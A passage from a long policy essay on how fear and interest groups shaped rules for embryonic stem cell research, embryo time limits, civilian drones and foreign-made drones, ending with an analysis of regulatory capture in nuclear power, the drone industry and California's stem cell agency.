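Scientists with other sources of money recovered first. Furman and colleagues found that output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% elsewhere, and that the top universities had nearly caught up after 2003. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who also held federal grants had to keep their federally funded work in a physically separate laboratory from work paid for by other sources, which was much easier at a university that could afford a second laboratory.

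Working with foreign partners also helped American researchers. Papers by Americans alone fell most, while those with foreign coauthors fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, perhaps because the partner abroad could work with newer cell lines.

This makes it hard to know whether the rule saved embryos. Nobody in the federal government counted how many embryos private laboratories destroyed, and some of the work moved abroad. The rule did stop taxpayers from paying for new destruction, but it probably achieved much less if the aim was to stop the destruction itself. A British-style law could have achieved more towards that aim.

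In November 2004, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years and gave priority to work that federal money could not support. That averaged about $300 million a year, compared with the roughly $24 million that the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. But opponents' lawsuits delayed the bonds until 2007, and other states were also slow to pay out, so state money explains little of the recovery that began in 2004.

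Proposition 71 was almost the opposite of a rule made in fear, but it was just as hard to revise. It put a right to do stem cell research in the state constitution. Legislators could amend its statutory provisions only after three years, and only with a 70% vote in both houses. Most of the cures emphasized in its campaign had not arrived by 2020, when voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion.

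### Did the limits produce a better cell?

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells by switching on four genes. The next year his team and Thomson's both did it with human cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, can be made without an embryo. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote at the time that the discovery had vindicated Bush.

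The best argument for this view is that restrictions make alternatives more valuable, much as the NIH guidelines pushed Boyer towards synthetic insulin. Yamanaka has also described looking at an embryo under a microscope, thinking of his daughters and wanting to find another way.

But Yamanaka worked in Japan, which had strict rules too, so American funding limits can hardly have been his main reason. He also found the four genes by starting with 24 that scientists associated with embryonic stem cells. Thomson argued in 2007 that the new method depended on years of work with embryos and that Bush's policy had slowed it down. Moral discomfort about embryos probably encouraged the search. The claim that withholding American money brought the new method sooner is much weaker, and nobody has tested it well.

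### Lifting the limits, and the pause of 2026

Barack Obama ended Bush's cut-off in March 2009. NIH could then support any line derived from an embryo left over at a fertility clinic, provided the donors had freely consented, and it approved the first lines that December. Dickey-Wicker still barred NIH from paying to derive the lines. Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells sued, and in August 2010 a judge stopped the funding. An appeals court let the funding resume about two weeks later and eventually ruled for the government.

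An executive order is easy to reverse. In a notice of 23 January 2026, NIH stopped considering new lines for approval while it reviewed whether science still needed embryonic stem cells. Scientists could keep using the 503 lines it had already approved. NIH noted that it had last approved a line in December 2023, and that its spending on embryonic stem cells had levelled off since 2019 while its spending on iPS cells was rising. The comment period closed in April, and NIH had apparently announced no decision by early December.

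The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2026), a conservative think tank, wants the funding to end. It argues that embryonic cells tend to form tumours and that researchers may be able to control this better in iPS and adult cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replied that embryonic cells remain the standard for judging the alternatives, and that several late-stage American trials already use them, including trials for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies, agreed that existing lines were enough for checking new iPS cells but asked NIH to lift the pause and set criteria for when a new line is necessary. FASEB's proposal seems the most sensible because it would make the review depend on what each line is for.

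*Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, published by PET, a British charity that supports embryo research, quotes the ISSCR as saying that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed". That claim is overstated, because federal money for work on new lines gives private laboratories a reason to derive them, which is why Bush chose a cut-off date. But so few people are submitting lines that the pause probably spares very few embryos and, for now, delays little research.

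### Clinics that never asked for a grant

Conditions on grants affect only people who want grants. During the political debate over embryos, hundreds of American businesses began selling injections of other stem cells, usually from the customer's own fat or bone marrow, for conditions ranging from sore knees to autism. Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 351 such businesses in 2016, with 570 clinics. Few had good evidence that their treatments worked. In 2017 doctors described three women who had each paid $5,000 to a Florida clinic and lost most or all of their sight after it injected cells from their fat into both eyes.

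This hazard was missed, but the funding rule was not at fault because it had a different purpose. The FDA, which regulates medicines, had the power to act but moved slowly. In 2017 it gave most clinics three years to comply with its rules, and it later extended the deadline to 2021. Clinics kept arguing that a patient's own cells were not a drug, even though a federal appeals court had rejected that argument in 2014. Another appeals court ruled against them in 2024. In 2025 Florida let doctors offer some stem cell treatments that the FDA has not approved, such as treatments for joint pain. The state law excludes cells from aborted fetuses, so legislators were still stricter about where the cells came from than about whether they worked.

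Licensing also leaves gaps. The HFEA complains that it has little power over fertility businesses that operate online and send patients elsewhere for the procedures that need a licence. Some of these businesses charge an "HFEA regulatory fee" although the HFEA does not regulate them. The HFEA also cannot fine clinics, so it may have to choose between a mild response and suspending a licence that patients depend on. Parliament last amended the Act in 2008, and the HFEA's methods of regulation have not changed since 1990.

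### Fourteen days or thirty

When Parliament set the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, and scientists began asking for more time. The ISSCR dropped its own absolute limit in 2021. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days. Its chief executive, quoted in PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, hoped that scientists would learn more about early pregnancy problems and congenital disease.

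On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further and proposed a 30-day limit, after a review that included a public dialogue. That would let scientists watch the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. Only Parliament can change the current limit, which is still 14 days. According to PoliticsHome, the government has not formally answered even the HFEA's 2023 proposals for updating the Act.

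Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, asks in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, since it restricted scientists very little at first and they wanted to move it once it did. She also points out that the people promising benefits stand to gain, and that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. This is the best evidence for the old slippery-slope fear. But the limit held for more than 35 years, including in 2016, when scientists would have moved it if they could do so whenever it suited them. Britain is now debating a change in public before anyone may legally go further.

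Nuffield's proposal ties extra time to a specific scientific need, so a project that could answer its question by day 20 would have no right to ten more days. The proposal does not settle what an embryo is worth, and people who oppose all embryo research will still object, reasonably enough given their premises.

Stem-cell-based embryo models raise the question again. Scientists make them without an egg or sperm, and some closely resemble early embryos. The models appear to fall outside the 14-day limit. Under a voluntary British code of 2024, a committee reviews each project individually, with no single time limit. The ISSCR's 2025 guidelines call for a scientific reason, a defined end point and oversight for every three-dimensional model, and they forbid putting one in a womb or growing it until it might survive as a baby.

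In September 2026, researchers were still debating which features of embryo models should matter morally. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed that month. The British law of 1990 could rely on a count of days because every embryo then began with fertilisation. A model can start at a later stage and skip earlier ones, so its age in days may be a poor guide to how far it has developed.

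## Forbidden unless exempted: civilian drones

For several years after 2007, American businesses needed the FAA's permission to fly drones, but the FAA had almost no way of giving it. By contrast, British law explains how scientists can get the licence they need to study embryos.

### A ban in a policy notice

Since 1981 the FAA had asked people who flew model aircraft to stay below 400 feet and keep away from spectators. The advice was voluntary, and some businesses later relied on it to fly for money. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), a notice of policy, ruled this out. Nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority, and the authority required depended on who was flying.

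| Operator | Authority needed in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Government body | A certificate for particular flights; the FAA had issued more than 50 in two years |
| Hobbyist | None beyond the voluntary advice of 1981 |
| Business | An experimental certificate, which did not allow flying for pay; the FAA had issued five |

The FAA and pilots worried that drones would hit other aircraft or people on the ground. *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), from AOPA, an association of private pilots, warned of "a potential three-dimensional minefield". Some drones were certainly dangerous, since the FAA's policy covered everything from four-ounce toys to aircraft of more than 25,000 pounds.

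The rule for small drones depended on the purpose of a flight, which was its obvious weakness. A hobbyist could photograph a field for fun, but a farmer needed permission to fly the same drone over it to check the crops. The FAA could reply that businesses would fly more often and over busier places, but that might justify some limits, hardly a ban on flying over an empty field.

The FAA said in the notice that it was already studying a separate category for drones that were small, slow and always within the operator's sight, which was a better approach. AIN (2007) reported that an FAA official told the industry that year not to expect routine flights before 2011. The FAA issued its general rule for small drones in 2016.

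### The foam aeroplane

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, filmed the University of Virginia campus for an advertising agency. His foam aircraft weighed less than five pounds and cost about $130. The FAA fined him $10,000 for careless or reckless flying, alleging that he had flown the aircraft through a tunnel with cars in it and at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge.

Pirker (2014) argued that the FAA was really punishing him for flying commercially, which no binding regulation prohibited. A judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties, agreed in March 2014. The NTSB's *Decisional Order* (2014) held that the 2007 notice was either a policy statement, which cannot bind the public, or an invalid attempt at a rule. To make a binding rule, the FAA should have published a proposal and waited 30 days before applying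 the final version. The judge added that if a model counted as an aircraft, the FAA could also regulate paper aeroplanes.

The full board reversed this eight months later. The NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2014) held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, so the ban on reckless flying applied to Pirker. It did not decide whether the commercial ban was binding. Pirker settled for $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting a violation, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

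The FAA kept enforcing its position. It proposed a fine of about $2 million against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, for unauthorised flights in New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014. SkyPan eventually paid $200,000, according to *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones* (Vanian, 2017). By using a policy notice, the FAA could restrict a new technology quickly, but businesses were left unsure for seven years whether the restriction was law.

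### Exemptions first, then a rule

A 2012 Act of Congress ordered the FAA to write a general rule for small drones, and Section 333 of the Act let the agency approve low-risk flights in the meantime. The FAA first used this power in September 2014, when it allowed six film and television companies, which had waited nearly four months, to fly drones over closed sets. The drones had to fly below 400 feet, in daylight and within sight of an operator who held a pilot's licence for ordinary aircraft.

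The FAA had granted about two dozen exemptions by February 2015, 1,000 by that August and more than 5,000 by August 2016. It kept up with demand partly by copying earlier decisions for similar applications. Even so, a wait of a few months is long in a young industry. Amazon waited eight months for permission to test a delivery drone outdoors, and told Congress in March 2015 that it had already stopped using the model the FAA had approved.

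The FAA could not have learned much from the exemptions before it drafted the general rule, because hardly anyone had an exemption when the agency published the draft, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in February 2015. But it did not finish the rule until June 2016. By then thousands of businesses had been flying small drones without the airworthiness certificate that the 2007 policy required, and the final rule dropped that requirement for everyone it covered.

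The rule, known as Part 107, lets anyone who passes a written test fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business. The operator must normally keep the drone below 400 feet and in sight. At first the rule also prohibited flying at night or over people not involved in the flight, but operators could apply for a waiver. The FAA thus allowed the flights it understood and kept the exemption system for the rest.

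Night flying is the best example of how this can work. The FAA proposed in 2019 to allow it without a waiver, and the change took effect in 2021. By the time of the proposal, the agency had granted more than a thousand waivers for night flying and received no reports of accidents under them. That record was much better evidence than the FAA had in 2007, although people who apply for waivers may be more careful than other drone operators.

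An agency also has to check what happens after it grants an exemption. The Transportation Department's inspector general complained in 2016 that the FAA did not verify whether operators understood or met the conditions of their exemptions. A business that ignored the conditions but had no accident would have looked to the FAA like one that complied.

The FAA issued the Remote ID rule in January 2021 so that drones overhead could be traced to their owners. Most drones must broadcast an identifying number, their position and the position of the operator or take-off point. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024. The system helps police find a careless owner but does much less against an attacker, who can switch the broadcast off or build a drone without it.

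### How dangerous are drones to aircraft?

The most alarming evidence came from pilots, who reported 238 drone sightings to the FAA in 2014 and more than 650 in roughly the first seven months of 2015. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, reviewed 764 reports and found that only 27 explicitly described a near miss, though newspapers often called the sightings near misses. Researchers at Bard College used a broader definition and counted 327 close encounters among 921 reports. The hobbyists had an interest in a low number, but the larger problem is that few reports gave a reliable distance and most of the drones were never recovered.

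Pilots also miss drones that are there. In a 2019 experiment by Ryan Wallace and colleagues, pilots coming in to land noticed a drone near the runway on only 30% of approaches, although they knew they might meet one. The reports therefore include balloons and birds mistaken for drones and leave out drones that nobody saw. They can show where people are worried and perhaps where drones are common, but they cannot be used to calculate a collision rate.

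Confirmed collisions are rare. In September 2017 a drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York and dented a rotor blade. The drone's owner was flying it from about two and a half miles away and could not see it. In January 2025 a drone tore a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Both aircraft landed safely, but the plane was out of service for several days while the fire burned. These cases prove the hazard is real, but two accidents are too few to estimate reliably how often collisions will happen.

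In *Do Consumer Drones Endanger the National Airspace?* (2016), Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond used 25 years of reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, and assumed that a drone is about as likely to hit an aircraft as a bird of similar weight is. They estimated that 2-kilogram drones would damage an aircraft once in every 1.87 million years of flying time, and injure or kill someone on board once in every 187 million years.

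These numbers sound so reassuring because they count the flying time of a single drone. If Americans own a million drones and fly each for 20 hours a year, that adds up to 20 million hours, or about 2,300 years, of flight annually. We should then expect one damaging collision roughly every 800 years (1.87 million ÷ 2,300). The Black Hawk accident happened 18 months after the study came out. A collision that soon would be surprising even if people flew five times as much, so the study's estimate of the risk is probably much too low.

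One likely reason is that birds often try to avoid aircraft, whereas people fly drones towards fires and other places where aircraft gather. The bird data are still useful evidence against assuming that having some drones in the sky is bound to cause disasters, because aircraft share the sky with billions of birds and very few people die as a result.

A drone also does more structural damage to an aircraft than a bird of the same weight at the same speed, because its motors, battery and camera are hard. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, found this in 2017 using computer simulations of a small quadcopter and a small fixed-wing drone striking an airliner and a business jet. The researchers checked the models by firing parts such as motors and batteries at metal plates. The finding undermines the comparison with birds, since an airliner built to survive a bird strike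 may fare worse against a drone of equal weight. The simulations begin at the moment of impact, so they do not measure how likely an impact is.

This evidence supports keeping drones away from airports and low-flying aircraft. It gives very little support to the ban on businesses flying drones at low altitude within the operator's sight, and Part 107 could reasonably have come several years earlier.

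### Gatwick, December 2018

On the evening of 19 December 2018, a security officer at London's Gatwick airport reported two drones. The airport closed its runway, and each time staff prepared to reopen it, somebody reported another sighting. The disruption lasted into 21 December and affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. easyJet put its own losses at £15 million.

Sussex Police recorded 129 sightings and judged 109 of them credible, because many came from airport staff, pilots and police officers. They arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. They closed the investigation in September 2019 without finding a culprit. No authenticated photograph of a drone over the airport has appeared.

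The police concluded that there had been at least two drones, though the chief constable admitted that some people had probably seen the force's own drones, sent up to search. The first report may have been right, but the later ones are weaker evidence. By then hundreds of people were watching a dark sky for lights, and each report gave the next witness a reason to interpret a light as a drone. This is close to the informational cascade that Kuran and Sunstein describe, with trained observers among the witnesses.

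The government quickly enlarged the no-fly zones around airports from 1 kilometre to about 5. It had already been considering a larger zone. Before Gatwick, ministers had also made the law requiring drone owners to register and take a test, although it did not take effect until November 2019. A 2021 Act gave the police more power to order people to land their drones and to search for drones.

A wider zone probably keeps some careless owners away from aircraft with little burden. But it would not have prevented the closure, because deliberately flying drones over Gatwick was already a crime, and there may have been no drones at all. The airport mainly lacked a way to tell whether a drone was there, so buying detection equipment was a more useful response than widening the zone.

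### New Jersey, late 2024

In November 2024 people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones at night, first near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. The reports spread across the state and then to neighbouring states. Some witnesses described machines as large as cars. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips, about 100 of which seemed worth following up.

Federal agencies said on 16 December that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars, and that the agencies had found nothing abnormal and no threat to the public. In January 2025 the new administration added that the FAA had authorised many of the flights for research and other purposes. Neither explanation accounts for every light, and a few unauthorised drones had entered military airspace, as they do in most years. But there was very little evidence of a large, hostile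 fleet.

Two days after saying there was no threat, federal officials began banning drones over parts of New Jersey, mostly around power stations and other infrastructure. The bans were a fairly harmless way for officials to show they were doing something. They lasted about a month and, unlike most of the rules in this history, ended on a fixed date.

The sightings also strengthened an older campaign to let local police stop drones. Federal law had allowed only a few national agencies to jam or seize a drone in flight. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extends that power to state and local forces. The approaching football World Cup probably influenced Congress at least as much as the New Jersey sightings did. More officers can now act against a real attack, but they may also bring down something harmless, so the law depends on police identifying lights in the sky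 more accurately than most witnesses did in 2024.

### Blood by air in Rwanda

Rwanda took a different approach. In February 2016 its government made an agreement with Zipline, an American company, to deliver blood to hospitals by drone, and the flights began that October. The FAA did not certify its first drone delivery airline until April 2019.

Zipline's drones fly far beyond the operator's sight and drop their packages by parachute. In *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) analyzed 12,733 blood orders from 2017 to 2019. The average drone delivery took about 50 minutes, 79 minutes faster than the estimated drive and 98 minutes faster than recorded road deliveries. Because hospitals could order blood when they needed it instead of storing it until it expired, the number of expired units had fallen by 67% a year after deliveries started.

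The time saved is hard to doubt, and 43% of the orders were emergencies. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. The fall in waste is somewhat less certain, because hospitals might have improved their stock-keeping for other reasons.

Zipline needed the Rwandan government's approval and worked with air traffic control. But the government had a clear use in mind, and it approved one operator for known routes before it had rules for everybody. Its job was also easier than the FAA's, because driving on Rwanda's hilly roads was slow and there were far fewer private planes for drones to hit. The FAA could not have copied the whole system in 2016, but it could have allowed more trials in remote places.

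### Beyond the operator's sight

American companies now deliver by drone, but flights beyond the operator's sight still depend on individual waivers and exemptions. Congress ordered a general rule in 2024. The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025, almost a year after the first deadline. The final version was due by 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December it was still under review at the White House, where it had been since July.

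The main dispute is about who gives way. Drones have had to yield to other aircraft, but under the proposal a pilot would sometimes have to yield to a drone if the plane was not broadcasting its position electronically. The change would not apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. Many small planes have no transmitter to broadcast their position, and their pilots may not be able to see a drone in time to avoid it. The 2019 experiment suggests that this objection is serious. The FAA reopened comments on the issue in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions.

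A cheap transmitter in every plane would remove much of the danger. People disagree partly about whether pilots should have to pay for it, given that drones arrived later.

The FAA is still gathering experience before it goes further. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a second round of trials, which will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

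### Foreign-made drones

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) effectively barred new models of foreign-made drones from the American market. Most electronic devices need the FCC's approval before anyone can import or sell them. The agency keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that cannot get approval because security officials consider it too risky. At those officials' direction, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their main components to the list. The ban names no country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that such listings are widely seen as aimed at China, the home of DJI, the world's largest drone maker.

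Shops may still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners may keep flying them. FCC (2026) lists the official reasons: attacks, unauthorised surveillance, theft of sensitive data, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Different concerns led to the FAA's rules, and the country of manufacture matters to only some of the FCC's reasons.

| Concern | Main federal response | Does it matter where the drone was made? |
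|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Part 107, Remote ID, proposed Part 108 | Very little |
| Spying on neighbours | Mostly left to the states | No |
| Attacks by a drone's operator | Flight bans, police powers, import ban | Very little |
| Data reaching a foreign government | Import ban | Yes |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Import ban | Yes |

Privacy concerns have had the weakest regulatory response. *FAA Settles Case Testing Legality of Commercial Drone Ban* (2015), from the privacy group EPIC, records the group's petition for federal rules on commercial drones. The FAA left privacy out of Part 107 because it considered privacy outside its safety role. Restricting Chinese drones would not protect privacy either, since a neighbour can see over a fence just as well with an American-made camera drone.

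The data argument is more plausible, because a manufacturer that controls a drone's software could make it send back pictures of a power station or port. But there is little public evidence that DJI does this. In August 2026, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider a separate case about a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military, after finding "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the claims against DJI (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The classified record may contain better evidence, but outsiders cannot weigh it. DJI has also sued over the FCC ban.

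The ban fits the data argument poorly because it left existing drones in use. DroneXL (2026) reported that the FCC has extended permission for their software updates until 2029 because cutting them off would have made the drones easier to hack. But in July 2026 the agency proposed stopping imports and sales of some models it had already approved. FCC (2026) describes one proposal that would cover "military-grade" drones, including the thermal-camera drones that fire crews use to find missing people and the drones that farmers use to spray pesticides.

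Like the FAA in 2007, the FCC began with a broad ban and then made exceptions. Two weeks after the listing, it exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared for its own use and those with enough American content. In June 2026 it exempted toy drones, which the Pentagon had found too simple to be a threat (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). Other manufacturers can apply for individual approval, but they must promise to move production to the United States, a condition that suits American manufacturers. The FAA at least assessed whether particular flights were safe before exempting them, but a promise to move production doesn't show whether the drones sold in the meantime send data abroad.

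## Who gained from the rules

American drone makers stood to gain when the FCC barred new foreign models, and big seed companies may have gained when getting a GM crop approved became too expensive for small rivals. But a firm can profit from a rule it did nothing to bring about, so we can't call a rule captured without knowing who pushed for it and whether the public lost by it.

### Three kinds of capture

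In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry might want cash from the government, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes, or fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy soon attracts new firms that take a share of it.

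In the early 1930s, railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

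Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, was surprised to find companies afraid of losing costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more illegal liquor. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The Baptists may also be right, so such an alliance does not make a rule bad.

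Experts can also capture a rule by writing it to benefit themselves. An agency that regulates a difficult technology depends on the people who understand it, and they may have careers or money at stake. Capture does not require bribery. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe they are serving the public.

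### What would prove capture

Stigler thought that researchers could work out the purpose of a rule from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that almost every rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They count a rule as captured only if an industry bent it deliberately and repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

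1. Say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone to prove wrong.
2. Show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

This is a demanding test, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it will miss some real cases. Some well-known alleged cases also fail it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and a colleague found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, and listeners and radio manufacturers also wanted the decision, though many scholars have treated it as a classic case of capture.

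A good safety rule can also favour big firms by accident. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, where large companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones.

Capture comes in degrees. Let B be a rule's benefit to the public, K its ordinary cost and C the loss that capture adds. If any net benefit is enough to justify a rule, then capture is weak when

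B − K − C ≥ 0

and strong when the total is negative. Suppose B is 100 and K is 60. If capture costs the public 20, the rule still leaves it 20 better off and somebody should fix it. If capture costs 50, the public would do better with no rule, or with an entirely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

They also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think the corrosive kind is now probably more common.

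On this test the evidence is strongest for nuclear power and weakest for GM crops.

| Case | Did those who gained push for it? | Did the public lose by it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear power before 1971 | Yes, but so did Congress | Probably | Weak capture is likely |
| 2. Limits on foreign drones | Yes, openly | Unclear, because much of the evidence is secret | Capture is plausible |
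| 3. California's stem cell agency | Yes | Nobody has shown it | Clear conflicts of interest, unproven capture |
| 4. Recombinant DNA | Yes | Probably not | Capture is only alleged |
| 5. GM crops | Mostly no | Probably, in Europe | Capture is only alleged |

### The agency that promoted what it regulated

In 1954 Congress told the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. These two duties conflicted within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced and little-tested type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's reactor safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

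According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not yet decided on the permit. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. It voted three to one in August to grant the permit, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

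The AEC was also close to the firms it regulated. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the AEC employed about 6,700 people in 1952, while its contractors employed about 135,000. General Electric ran the AEC's Hanford works, which made material for bombs, and was also building a power reactor for a utility. In 1957 the company told Congress it would stop work on that reactor unless the government helped insure against accidents. Congress then added $500 million of cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered.

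Industry was often the reluctant partner, even though all this looks like corrosive capture. Utilities doubted that nuclear power would be profitable. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nearly all nuclear legislation, feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, and threatened to make the AEC build reactors itself if private firms did not move faster. When the AEC put growth first, it was doing much of what Congress had asked. Moss and Carpenter reach a similar conclusion about the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Oil companies did influence it, but voters and legislators had also given it conflicting aims.

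Benson calls the alliance of utilities, the AEC and the Joint Committee the "uranium triangle", and argues that activists and ambitious politicians broke it up in the 1970s. In October 1971 the new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. Congress split the AEC in 1974. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and gave its work to committees less friendly to the industry.

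Public alarm therefore seems to have weakened existing regulatory capture, the opposite of what we would expect from Stigler's theory. But President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency partly to approve plants faster, which complicates this account.

Benson found that longer reviews were linked to fewer incidents. This fits the idea that the AEC's earlier reviews were too lax, but it does not show that utilities made them lax.

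Walker and Wellock also point out that the AEC's staff imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes. In June 1971 the agency proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, despite the industry's protests. Both historians worked for the NRC, which has some interest in how people remember its predecessor, although Walker says it placed no restrictions on his research. Weak capture still best describes the AEC before 1971, and Congress was at least as responsible for it as the utilities were.

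Coal companies gained when nuclear rules were tightened, so they had an obvious motive to support stricter rules, but nobody has shown that fossil fuel companies shaped them. Critics of the anti-nuclear movement point out that an oil executive, Robert O. Anderson, helped pay for the founding of Friends of the Earth in 1969. That donation to a campaign group does not show that the industry influenced the NRC's requirements.

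### American drone makers and their Chinese rival

The firms that would profit from limits on Chinese drones asked for them openly. Skydio, a Californian manufacturer and one of DJI's main American rivals, lobbied in Washington for restrictions. In 2023 the industry's trade association, AUVSI, launched the Partnership for Drone Competitiveness, a campaign for limits on Chinese drones and government help for American ones. Security officials and members of Congress who feared China made the public-interest case for restrictions.

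This is much better evidence of intent than we have for most of the other cases, though it is weaker evidence of cause. The US Army told its units to stop using DJI drones in August 2017, before Skydio had sold its first drone, so the security worry did not begin with Skydio's lobbying. DJI lobbied hard on the other side, and police forces and farmers who relied on its drones objected too.

It is harder to say whether the public lost. A December 2024 defence law gave the security agencies a year to examine DJI and required the FCC to list the company if none of them finished. DJI asked for the examination, but the default gave the agencies little reason to look closely and allowed a ban without any finding of danger.

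The government then listed all foreign-made drones. This seems far too broad for a worry about Chinese data collection, and it suits American manufacturers very well. An innocent explanation is that a narrower ban would tempt DJI to sell its designs through companies in other countries. The ban on foreign components also hurt American firms that bought motors and batteries abroad, so the industry did not get everything it might have wanted.

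Political connections have added to the suspicion. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, joined the advisory board of Unusual Machines, an American maker of drone parts, in November 2024 and held shares in the company. That is a motive, but a convincing case would also need evidence that the company sought the ban and that its efforts affected the decision.

Stigler's theory does explain one feature of the policy, the use of an import ban rather than a subsidy for American drones. A subsidy would have shown up in the budget, but a ban instead makes customers pay higher prices and leaves them with less choice. Fire crews and farmers are paying those prices whether or not the ban makes anyone safer.

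### Grant-makers with grants to win

California created its stem cell agency in reaction to federal limits on stem cell research, so any capture there involved public money more than a rule made in fear. Robert Klein, a property developer, helped write Proposition 71, the measure that created the agency, led the campaign for it and became the agency's first chairman. Patients' groups made the moral case, and universities and biotechnology investors stood to receive money. The measure gave many of the 29 seats on the agency's board to people from institutions that could apply for its grants.

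The risk was real. In 2007, on Klein's advice, board member John Reed wrote to the agency's staff to contest their rejection of a grant of about $638,000 to a scientist affiliated with the institute Reed ran. In 2014 the agency's president, Alan Trounson, left and about a week later joined the board of StemCells Inc., a company to which the agency had awarded roughly $19 million.

By one journalist's count, about nine-tenths of the agency's money went to institutions with links to its board. This is weaker evidence of favoritism than it seems, because the board included people from Stanford and the University of California, which would have won much of the money from any panel. Board members also had to stay out of votes on their own institutions' applications, and scientists from outside California scored the proposals.

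In 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, warned that the board's competing interests could bias its decisions, though it did not identify any grant as improper. The next year, board members from institutions that received grants stopped voting on any grants. Proposition 71 could have included this obvious rule from the start.

Bush's limits on federal stem cell funding also benefited some institutions. His cut-off date made the older cell lines more valuable, and an institute linked to the University of Wisconsin owned several of the most useful ones. In 2005 NIH gave that institute about $16 million to run a national stem cell bank. This was gain without capture, since Bush chose the date for moral reasons and there is no sign that Wisconsin asked for it.

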